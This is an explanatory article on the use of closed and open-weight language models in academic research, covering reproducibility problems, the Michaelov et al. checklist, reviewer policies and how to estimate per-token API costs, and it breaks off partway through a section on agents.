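# Closed and open-weight language models in academic research: cost, access and reproducibility

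## Closed and open-weight models in research

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, computing a probability for each possible next piece and choosing among them. Researchers in many fields now study these models or use them as tools to classify documents, extract facts from text or run behavioural experiments. Closed and open-weight models differ in who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else has to use the model through the developer's service or a licensed host. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with a large enough computer can run the model. Closed models are usually easier to start using, but a company owns them, sets their price and can withdraw them. Since 2023, researchers have argued over how much science should rely on them.

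### Tokens, weights and API calls

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text and often parts of words. A short common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word is split into several. The program running the model turns the tokens into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability might fall on "Paris", with a little on "the" and "located". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

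How it picks is a separate matter from the weights. A program can always take the likeliest token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. With a random draw, the same weights can give two different answers to the same question. The probabilities are also useful to researchers in their own right, for instance as a measure of how confident a model is in a label. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms and add:

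log P(t₁ … tₙ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is a log probability. Researchers with the model's weights can compute all the terms, but those who rent access to the model get only what the provider returns, which may be just text.

Running an open-weight model takes enough memory to hold its weights. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) reports that Qwen-8B, a fairly small model with about eight billion weights, needs roughly 8 GB to load and more to run. That figure assumes one byte per weight. Developers commonly publish models in a two-byte format, which doubles the memory needed to load them. The largest open-weight models are many times bigger and need several specialised processors (GPUs) working together.

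A researcher who has no such machine can pay to use a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the model over the internet and receive the answer. Each request contains a key that identifies the paying account, the name of the model, the text (known as the prompt) and settings such as temperature and the maximum length of the answer. The provider's servers run the model and send back the answer, normally with a count of the input and output tokens. A study that classifies 50,000 news articles might send one request per article from a short script that runs overnight.

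Providers can do more than run the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists instructions that the provider puts before the user's text, filters that change the output, web search, hidden reasoning steps and undisclosed rules for choosing tokens. When researchers refer to "the model", they are therefore often referring to a larger system that contains one or more language models.

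Providers charge by the token because their costs grow with the number of tokens. Each output token takes another pass through the model's weights on expensive processors, and the input has to go through them too. At a flat price per question, labelling a one-line social media post would cost as much as summarising a 300-page court file. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) points out that someone who runs an open-weight model in-house pays for hours of hardware instead, so tokens affect the cost only through the time they take to process.

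### From chat window to fully open release

Access to a model comes in degrees. The most restricted form is a chat window, such as ChatGPT in a browser, where users control little beyond what they type. According to Michaelov and colleagues, most chat products add their own hidden, undocumented prompt, and Claude is one of the few whose developer publishes any part of it. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two members of the same research team may in effect be using different systems.

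An API gives researchers more control. They can often request a particular dated version of a model, set the temperature and send the same instructions thousands of times without retyping them. The company keeps the weights. In July 2026, an API was the only way to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from one's own software, and neither model could run on a customer's hardware.

Researchers who download a model's weights have the model itself. Current examples of open-weight models include Qwen, DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi, all from Chinese developers, as well as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Some companies release both open and closed models. OpenAI's main models are closed, but it released the open-weight GPT-OSS in August 2025. Michaelov and colleagues define "open-weight" fairly strictly. The developer must supply the complete weights, the tokenizer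 (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to obtain the model's whole probability distribution for any input.

Researchers can use open-weight models without running them on their own hardware, because many companies host these models and sell access by the token. As with a closed model, a researcher who uses Llama this way has some uncertainty about what the host has done to the model, but can change hosts or download the weights later and check.

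Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, so nobody outside the company can establish what a model was trained on before a study tested it. Fully open models, such as the current Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, also come with their training data, training code and intermediate versions. Fully open models have been weaker, however. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect ratings of words, reports that research-based models performed worse than both commercial and open-weight ones.

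### The dispute that began in 2023

For some years, anyone could download the leading models in language research. Google released BERT in 2018 and T5 the year after, and researchers ran them on university machines, modified them and shared them. But when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it let outsiders use the model only through an API. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, OpenAI gave users only days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a code-writing model used in about a hundred papers, as the newsletter AI Snake Oil reported in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*.

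*Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) argues that researchers should not be required to compare their methods with closed models. Anna Rogers works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and she was concerned that peer reviewers in the field expect papers to include a comparison with whatever system is currently popular. She proposed this rule: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

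Rogers considered several kinds of claim that papers make. A team whose new method beats GPT-4 cannot say why, because it does not know GPT-4's size, training data or design. GPT-4 may already use something similar, or may have had the test questions in its training data. A team that builds a new test may spoil it for a company's next model by sending it to that company, if the company trains on user input. ChatGPT's ability to play chess, badly, is much less of a discovery about language models if its training text contained a great many chess games. When researchers document a bias, the company can patch that particular output without fixing the cause. Rogers still wanted independent scrutiny of commercial systems, and suggested studying their effects on users and society, which a quick patch cannot erase. She also allowed that GPT-4's scores were informative as an upper bound, a sign of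 what some unknown mixture of methods and data could achieve.

Rogers defined "open" more strictly than today's "open-weight". She called a model open only if people can download it, run it offline and share it even after the provider stops offering it, and if its developers document the training data of each version. She counted all other models as closed. Most popular open-weight models would fail the training-data condition, and her argument about contaminated tests applies to them too. The psycholinguists' guide raises the same concern about any model with unknown training data, including open-weight ones. Her points about versions that change or disappear are much weaker for a model stored on the researcher's own disk.

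In an April 2023 column in *Nature*, Arthur Spirling, a political scientist then at New York University, called open-source models an ethical way forward for science. As ChemistryViews summarised it in *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he objected to using closed models in research because companies do not let outsiders inspect them, nobody knows which documents they were trained on, and a company may change its training data or business model whenever it likes. He wanted researchers to build open models together, following the example of BLOOM, a multilingual model that the company Hugging Face had built with more than 1,000 volunteer researchers and some French government money. Spirling acknowledged that such projects had less funding than commercial ones and called for pooling resources across countries.

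Meta at first shared Llama with researchers case by case, and the same summary cautions that research that relies on free models from companies still depends on corporate goodwill. That was a fair prediction, since companies, not academic consortia, supply most of the open-weight models that researchers use today. A company can decline to publish the next version, although it cannot recall weights that a laboratory has already downloaded.

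Later papers asked for less than a ban. In *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research*, Ollion, Shen and colleagues (2024) discussed the models' merits as well as their limits for social science. In *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) asked researchers to justify their use of closed models. Most recently, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, published in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, that closed models put both at risk. They recommend that psychologists prioritize open models and adopt standard reporting practices. Standard reporting matters for the many studies that will still use closed models, because readers can at least learn which model the researchers used, when and how.

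A softer version of Rogers' rule survives at ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It now tells reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if the comparison bears directly on the paper's claim. Rogers wrote the October 2024 update of its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, which points chairs to that instruction. In its publication ethics policy, the ACL also encourages authors who need language models to choose "ethically-sourced and open models". In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed models.

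Complaints about closed research tools predate language models and extend beyond them. *Scientists increasingly depend on 'black-box' tools they cannot control or fully understand*, from the University of Exeter, describes satellite products with proprietary processing and wildlife trackers that give researchers an animal's computed location but not the raw data. Ecologists use these tools because they would often have no data otherwise, and researchers keep using closed language models for a similar reason.

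### Why researchers still choose closed models

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides the best count of which models researchers use. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles for model names and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned one. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that rely on a single family of models are the most informative, since their authors had to pick one.

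| Model family | Share of single-family papers, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% |
| Gemini (closed) | 6.2% |
| Claude (closed) | 4.0% |
| Qwen (open-weight) | 22.0% |
| Llama (open-weight) | 8.6% |
| All open-weight families | 44.0% |

GPT's share was 80.9% in 2023, so the shift toward open weights is large, though closed models still hold a little over half. Dunivin warns against treating the shift as evidence that researchers have embraced open science. Qwen accounts for half of the open-weight choices, and researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Cost, language coverage and local availability may explain these choices as much as support for open science does. Counts of model names also don't distinguish teams that ran Qwen on their own machines from teams that paid a host.

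Researchers most readily cite performance as their reason for staying with closed models. The psycholinguists' guide found proprietary models significantly better at its tasks in 2025. It argues that quality may outweigh openness when the aim is to publish word ratings as close as possible to human judgments, but that openness and the proper use of public money should count for more when the difference is small. The size of the gap now depends heavily on the task and on which month's models one compares.

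Researchers can use a closed model with a laptop and a payment method, but running an open-weight model of comparable strength takes machines that many departments do not own and someone to look after them. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied a Reddit forum for enthusiasts who run models on their own computers. Members valued the consistency and privacy of local models, and one used them in therapy work to protect patients. But they also complained about installation, with one calling a piece of software a "usability nightmare", and conceded that commercial APIs were cheaper for very long inputs. A historian or a nurse researcher with a three-month grant will probably not find local models easier to run than these hobbyists did.

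Researchers also use closed models partly out of habit. Early papers used GPT, later researchers wanted comparable results, and reviewers asked for GPT results. Rogers described this loop in 2023, and it still gives authors a reason to include a closed model that their question may not need. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers who use a proprietary model also run at least one open model, so that part of the work remains repeatable if the proprietary model changes.

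## Deciding whether a closed model can answer the research question

Whether a closed model is adequate depends on what the researchers want to claim. A historian who asks GPT to find a misdated letter can check the answer against the letter, but a psychologist who writes that language models share a human memory bias is making a claim about models she has not tested, including later versions of the one she has. Michaelov and colleagues built a framework around this difference in March 2026. It covers studies whose conclusions should hold beyond the answers collected, even if the only broader conclusion is that the same model should behave similarly on similar data. They argue that closed models obstruct such conclusions through versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

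### The versioning problem

A researcher who tests a model and then makes general claims about it assumes that its name will keep referring to the same model. With a closed model, only the company can know whether it does. The name "gpt-4o" covered three dated snapshots, and OpenAI could change the default whenever it released another. ChatGPT changes more often, and OpenAI has not always announced the changes or made them for all users at once. A company can also change a filter, the hardware or the number of bits that store each weight without retraining the model, and users rarely learn of such changes.

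Michaelov and colleagues warn against assuming that a new version of a model will behave much like the old one. Even adding more training text of a similar kind can abruptly change a model's behaviour, and researchers have measured large differences between versions of hosted models with the same name.

Requesting a dated snapshot helps where one exists, but few papers record one. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, found that only 14% of mentions of closed models in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, gave an exact snapshot. Some recent models have no dated name to record. For example, the default snapshot on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is just "gpt-6-astra".

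Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let researchers choose an exact model version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give researchers some assurance that they can trust both. They knew of no provider that offered all this. They advise authors to report the approximate version and the date of the experiment, so that readers can at least tell when they should not expect the same behaviour.

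Downloaded weights remove most of the reproducibility problem because the file does not change. Researchers should still note when and where they downloaded it, keep a copy if the licence allows, and report their software and hardware, which can affect the output.

### The credit assignment problem

If a chatbot answers 95 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly, the language model may be good at arithmetic, or the company may have connected it to a calculator. An outsider cannot tell which, or whether hidden prompts, web search or the rules for picking tokens affected the answers. Guardrails are a particular problem for psychologists. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) points out that the guardrails that stop GPT from discussing weapons or telling racist jokes might also push its moral judgments towards a particular view. A researcher who takes those judgments to reflect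 the training text may instead be studying the effects of company policy.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much the system around a model matters. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chat systems and to the closest matching models on the companies' APIs. They asked each question five times through the chat system and five times through the API, in a fresh chat with memory off, and sent the paired requests within seconds of each other. They turned off tools such as web search or, with Gemini, told the model not to search.

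Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the chat window, and the answers were more consistent. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. Some models also ranked differently depending on the interface. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8% and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.5% through the API, but in the chat window they scored 90.8% and 93.9%.

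Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat window. They added publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden prompts, but the average absolute gap between the two routes only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and the amount of reasoning also had little effect. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the team could not confirm that both routes ran the same weights. They therefore could not tell which part of the system causes the gap.

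Smaller comparisons also show that results can differ between a model's chat interface and its API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both and found lower hostility scores through the API. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of answers to health questions, ChatGPT displayed a short preamble before every GPT-5.4 answer, and the API did not. Anyone measuring the length or readability of medical advice would have to decide whether to count the preamble.

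Providers could solve the problem by hosting a bare language model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting researchers control every component. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that researchers could otherwise study the product as a whole, provided it stayed stable, and give up on explaining why it behaves as it does. Researchers who have the weights can run the model without the product's other components.

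### The information restriction problem

A chat window returns text and nothing else, which rules out some of the most direct ways of testing a language model. To find out whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compare pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". With access to the probabilities, a researcher subtracts one sentence's log probability from the other's:

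Δ = log P(Every child has studied) − log P(Every child have studied)

If Δ is positive, the model is more likely to produce the grammatical sentence than the ungrammatical one. The model's score is the share of pairs with a positive Δ, which researchers can calculate without asking the model any questions.

A researcher who gets only text can't compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and has to ask it, for instance, which is better English. Hu and Levy argue that this is a different task, because the model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and report a verdict. It could fail at that and still use verbs correctly in its own writing. Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 line. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best score, and the two methods agreed less as the questions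 moved further from predicting the next word. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has not learned the grammar.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran a similar comparison on 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Both methods gave high accuracy but often disagreed about individual pairs, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when the researchers read the probabilities, while larger models did better when asked. This weakens Hu and Levy's advice for large models, at least if only accuracy matters. It also means that question-based tests favour large models. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that such tests therefore overrate closed models, which are often larger and more heavily tuned to follow instructions.

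Their other example concerns common sense. "Marissa forgot to bring her pillow on her camping trip", so she fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would work and water would not, but neither may be the model's most likely next word. Suppose the model gives "clothes" a probability of 40%, "leaves" 0.5% and "water" 0.001% (invented figures). "Leaves" is then 500 times as likely as "water", but a researcher who sees only the chosen word will mostly see "clothes".

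Some APIs return part of what is missing. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, a researcher can request log probabilities for the tokens the model wrote and for up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. Those 20 might include "leaves" but almost certainly not "water", and the reference describes no way to submit a finished sentence for scoring. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed that ability from a GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted their paper. Some newer models don't return even the partial list. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log probability settings whenever the model's reasoning is on, and reasoning can be switched off in the smaller GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra.

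OpenAI's API offers a partial workaround, a setting that adds a fixed amount to the scores of chosen tokens before the system picks one. Adding the same large amount to "leaves" and "water" should force a choice between them without changing their relative odds, so repeated requests would show which is more likely. This is laborious and works only if each option is a single token and the model accepts the setting. Michaelov and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they call such tests impossible for closed models, though the tests are impossible through a chat window and some APIs.

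The restriction also matters outside linguistics. A doctor who uses a model for diagnosis needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be correct, and most ways of estimating that start from the output probabilities. Asking the model for a percentage is no substitute, because the number it writes need not match the probability it assigned to the diagnosis. Free text is also hard to score, because many answers can be correct and automatic graders make systematic mistakes.

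### Verdicts by research goal

Michaelov and colleagues combine the three problems into a verdict for each kind of research goal. The example claims are added here for illustration.

| Research goal | Example claim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | At least one system did this, once | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that others can check | This proof is correct | Yes | Yes |
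| Model evaluation | This model scores 80% on this test | Only in principle, if the versioning problem is dealt with | Yes |
| Model comparison | Model A does this better than model B | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are dealt with | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Models make this error because of how they were trained | Only in principle, if all three problems are dealt with | Yes |
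| Studying internal mechanisms | This part of the network produces this behaviour | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

"Only in principle" is close to "no" in practice, because the fixes depend on guarantees that providers do not give. On a strict reading of the table, most published benchmark scores for closed models do not count as evidence of how those models will perform in future.

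The table by Michaelov and colleagues puts all closed models in one column, whether the researcher typed into a chat window or requested a dated snapshot that returns log probabilities, even though the snapshot is clearly the better instrument. In the row on evaluation, they call only for a fix to versioning, although they write elsewhere that hidden components threaten evaluation too. The two statements are consistent if the whole product is being evaluated.

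### The checklist

Michaelov and colleagues turn the framework into three questions for authors, who answer yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer.

1. Do any of the main claims depend on how a model trained by someone else behaves in general? Authors can answer no if they report only that something happened once, or if they used a model only to generate candidate solutions and checked those by other means. They can then skip the other questions.
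2. Is the system clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to check? For an open-weight model, authors need at least a link and a download date. A model that is available only through a chat window or an API generally fails, unless the provider guarantees that the complete system stays the same. Authors who answer no need a strong justification in the paper.
3. Is there enough information about the model to support the claim? Text output can be enough for a benchmark score. A claim that a model has some general ability usually needs output probabilities, and perhaps details of the training data.

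### Four invented studies

**Labelling survey answers.** A sociologist has 12,000 written answers about why people left their last job, and she wants a closed model to sort them into eight reasons. Her conclusions are about workers, so she can answer no to the first question if she checks the labels independently. Two assistants might label 500 random answers by hand, without seeing the model's labels, and she would report the agreement for each reason. The sample should cover the whole run in case the model changed partway through. If the labels prove accurate, she can publish a dataset that remains valid after the company retires the model. Information restriction hardly matters here, because an API that lists the 20 most likely tokens would probably include all eight labels.

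A researcher who uses a closed model to label survey answers has a further problem if she repeats the survey a year later with whichever version is then available. More people might seem to be leaving their jobs over pay only because the new version labels the answers differently. She would have to relabel the old answers with the new version, or validate the labels from both rounds by hand.

Suppose legal scholars want to know whether a closed model or an open-weight one is better at spotting unfair clauses in contracts. The closed model gets 86% and the open-weight model 83%. That difference is smaller than the average difference Wang and colleagues found between two ways of accessing the same company's model. The scholars can report that one product, through one API, in certain weeks, scored higher on these contracts, but not that its size or its training on legal text was the reason.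 With two open-weight models, they could fix the prompts and settings, score every clause by probability and let others repeat the test. If a legal-aid office only wants to know which service to buy this month, though, a product comparison that reports its dates is the right study.

A closed model is the right choice for psychologists who want to measure how far a popular chatbot shifts people's views on nuclear power. Michaelov and colleagues say that researchers who study the effects of AI on people should generally use the systems people actually use, and explain why. The psychologists should study the product itself rather than the API because, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, points out, people who use chatbots do not encounter the API. The difference between the two can be large for this kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested whether models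 side with people who ask if they were in the wrong, even when the story is reversed, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the chat window than through the API.

The psychologists would answer no to the second question on the checklist, justify that answer, and present their result as an estimate for one product over one period. If they instead wanted to learn whether statistics persuade better than personal stories, they would need a chatbot only to deliver the arguments. An open-weight model would then be the better choice, because other laboratories could use it to deliver the arguments in the same way.

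Michaelov and colleagues give finding a mathematical proof as a case where closed models are appropriate. Suppose a mathematician works with a closed model for a week and obtains a proof of a lemma. Other mathematicians, or a proof-checking program, can check each step without knowing the hidden prompt or the model's version. If she also claims that the model can prove lemmas of this type, she is evaluating the model, and readers would need to know how many attempts failed and how much she steered the successful one.

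### Objections to the framework

Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is generally a bad reason to choose a closed model, because claims about that performance have the same three problems. This is their reply to the many researchers who would say that only closed models are strong enough for their work. Like Rogers, they do accept a closed model's score as an upper bound, even if it is unstable.

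This argument works well against leaderboards but much less well against the sociologist. She does not have to trust anyone's report, because she can run both models on her 500 hand-labelled answers. If the closed model gets 90% right and the best open-weight model she can run gets 70%, choosing the open-weight model would put thousands of extra errors into her data. Dong and colleagues add that researchers studying a newly released system could not have picked another model. An existence proof covers only part of that work, because it can show that the strongest available system managed a task but not that the system is unable to do it, and researchers and governments often want to know both.

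Others object that open-weight models are hard to run. Michaelov and colleagues answer that this difficulty does not make an unreliable inference reliable, and that an easy study is of little use if it supports no conclusion. They also point to free software, companies that host open-weight models cheaply, and publicly funded services that give researchers access to a model's internal states.

The first part of the reply is right, but only for studies that a closed model cannot support. The second part is too optimistic about hosting. Michaelov and colleagues say that hosted open-weight models resolve the versioning problem, yet they also say that quantization, hardware and software change a model's behaviour, and the host controls all three. Most researchers also can't necessarily run a large model just because it is available. In Dong and colleagues' papers, 44% of the mentions of open-weight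 models of known size were of models with seven or eight billion weights. A scholar who replaces a frontier closed model with one of these gets a more repeatable experiment on a much weaker model, and may no longer be answering the original question.

A third objection is that hundreds of millions of people use the closed products, so researchers should study them. Michaelov and colleagues agree, comparing such work to earlier research on gender bias in Google Translate and noting that finding a harmful behaviour even once can matter. They concede that the results generalize poorly, but give little guidance on how a field should build on findings that may no longer hold after the next release. Repeating the same test on successive versions and on rival products would help, since an effect that recurs is unlikely to come from one company's hidden prompt.

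### What reviewers can ask for

Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat stable versions and credit assignment as necessary parts of a methods section. In their view, reviewers could validly reject a paper that draws conclusions from closed models without addressing the threats or limiting its claims accordingly. They also suggest that editors make the checklist part of submission.

ACL Rolling Review allows reviewers to ask for a closed-model baseline only if the paper's claim depends on it. Its guidelines justify the rule on grounds similar to those Rogers gave, contaminated tests and missing information. They also criticize the assumption behind many such requests that only the best models are worth studying scientifically.

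If a paper proposes a cheaper way of tagging parts of speech in Hausa, a reviewer who is curious how ChatGPT would do can suggest a comparison, but should not count its absence against the paper. If the paper claims that its method beats every existing system, however, the reviewer may reasonably ask for the comparison, since the claim covers ChatGPT.

Under the same guidelines, reviewers should check that authors explain their choice of models, validate any model used as an automatic judge, and avoid drawing conclusions about language models in general from models of one size. Those checks also apply to open-weight studies, many of which test only small models. The guidelines don't tell reviewers to mark a paper down for using a closed model, and Dong and colleagues found that 57% to 63% of papers at the field's three main conferences since 2023 used one.

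## Estimating the cost of a study that pays per token

A researcher who has settled on a closed model needs a figure for the budget before sending the first request. Providers publish their prices per million tokens, so the core of the estimate is short:

cost = items × passes × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Items are whatever the model processes, such as survey answers, abstracts or test questions, and a pass is one run through all of them. The token counts are averages per item. Input includes the instructions because the researcher's script sends them with every item. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly three quarters of an English word, so 1,000 tokens is about 750 words.

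That formula leaves out some costs that can be larger than the ones it includes. Many models now write hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output. Some requests fail or return something unusable, so the researcher has to send them again. Many studies also pay a second model to grade the first one's answers. A fuller version is:

cost = items × passes × (1 + retry rate) × [input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price] + grading + tool fees

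The same formula gives the cost of grading, with the first model's answers included in the input. Tool fees apply when the model searches the web or runs code. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens that the results add to the input. One search per item would therefore add at least $500 to a study of 50,000 items.

### Labelling 50,000 texts

In late November 2026, the most expensive general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*; OpenAI, *Flagship models*). Their predecessors each cost $10 for input and $50 for output.

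Suppose a political scientist wants one of these models to label 50,000 newspaper articles by topic. Each request contains 1,000 tokens, including the instructions, and each answer is 50 tokens long, enough for a label and a one-sentence explanation.

- Input per article: 1,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.008
- Output per article: 50 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.002
- One pass: 50,000 × $0.010 = $500

One pass is rarely enough for a paper, because the labels may depend on how she words the instructions, and the model may label the same article differently on a second try. If she tests three wordings and runs each five times, she pays for 15 passes, or $7,500. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per article, the output grows from 50 tokens to 1,050, each article costs 5 cents instead of 1, and the total rises to $37,500.

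The same study costs far less on smaller models. Willison's running record of model prices, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (2026), lists several at $0.10 and $0.50, an eightieth of the price of the top models.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One pass, no reasoning | One pass, 1,000 reasoning tokens | Fifteen passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $500 | $2,500 | $37,500 |
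| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $250 | $1,250 | $18,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $125 | $625 | $9,375 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $62.50 | $312.50 | $4,688 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $6.25 | $31.25 | $469 |

The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, but each company cuts text into tokens in its own way and sometimes changes the method. Willison ran the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through Anthropic's token counter and got 2,356 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3,341 for its successor, Sonnet 5. The Spanish text came to 4,747 tokens on Sonnet 5, so studying Latin American newspapers may cost about 40% more than studying the same amount of content in British ones. The Mandarin text cost almost the same as the English. Anthropic lets researchers count a request's tokens before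 sending it, and they should use the count for the exact model they plan to run.

Some surcharges are easy to miss. Both companies add 10% when a customer requires processing in a particular region, which an ethics board might require for participants' data. Very long documents can also cost more per token. OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for any GPT-6 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens, and Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. A historian who submits whole books should check these thresholds first.

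### Why the estimate slips

The count of reasoning tokens is the least predictable number in the formula. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that they made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across test runs with reasoning switched on. In the labelling example they make up 80%.

Researchers cannot avoid reasoning tokens with GPT-6 Astra, because its reasoning is always on. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) tried to switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5, but the API returned an error. Both models now have successors, but it is still unsafe to budget for a top model as if it won't reason. The $500 pass is best treated as a lower bound that a model will approach only if it reasons very little on easy texts.

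Moon also measured how much the cost of a single request can vary. He gave several models the 30 problems from a 2026 American mathematics competition and recorded the cost of each call. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30, at a median cost of $0.10 per call and a mean of $0.22. Its most expensive call cost $1.99, almost a third of the total. Multiplying the median by the number of items would have given a budget of less than half the actual cost. Pilot studies should therefore report the mean and include enough items to capture some of the expensive calls.

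Moon's main experiment compared requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that set effort to "high" with requests that left the setting out. The two should behave alike, since the model's documentation says high is the default. Over 150 calls each, the explicit requests cost 8.0 cents a call and the others 7.0 cents, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Moon always queued the explicit request first, which could have affected the result, and the study covers only one model and 30 problems. Still, a gap of about 15% between supposedly equivalent settings is a good reason to add a contingency to any estimate.

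A cap on output length limits spending, but a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns no answer, and the provider charges for the tokens anyway. Moon saw this happen in preliminary runs.

A researcher who pilots on a well-known test and then runs the study on new material could underestimate the bill many times over, because a model can use far fewer tokens on questions it has memorised. In Moon's early tests, a Claude Sonnet model answered two problems from the 2025 competition with about 10 output tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. The problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition took 755 and 1,627 tokens. The most likely explanation is that the model saw the older problems in training.

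Models differ so much in token use that the one with the lower list price may cost more to use. Chen and colleagues, whose 2026 study Moon summarises, found that the order of list prices didn't match the order of actual costs in about a third of 336 comparisons. Willison gives a current example from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember have the same list price for short prompts, but at the same "xhigh" effort setting, Haiku cost about $0.25 per task, Muse Ember $0.12 and Luna $0.10. Luna also scored much lower than the other two.

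### Prices that move during a grant

Researchers often apply for grants a year before the work starts, but prices now change within months. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the cuts the two companies made between June and September 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, cut the price by 80% in July, and released GPT-6 Luna in September at half the new input price and less than half the new output price. A pass through the 50,000 articles without reasoning would have cost $65 in June and $6.25 three months later. Anthropic's smallest model also became cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), dated 31 August, lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 for input and $5 for output, ten times what Haiku 5.5 costs now.

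Prices also rise. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 with a notice that both would double on 1 December 2026. A team that piloted in November and ran its study in December would have paid twice what it had estimated from the pilot.

A lower price per token doesn't necessarily reduce the total bill. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, in which the cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level while total spending kept rising. People used the better models for longer tasks.

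Because token prices change, a cost figure in a paper needs a date, and token counts are more useful than a dollar total. A reader can multiply last year's token counts by this year's prices, but cannot recover the counts from the dollar total alone.

### Agents

The labelling study sends one request per item. An agent works in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner, and at each step its software usually sends the model the whole record of the work so far. The input therefore grows with every step. If the first request contains t₀ tokens and each step adds d more, then over s steps the model reads

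total input = s × t₀ + d × s(s − 1) / 2

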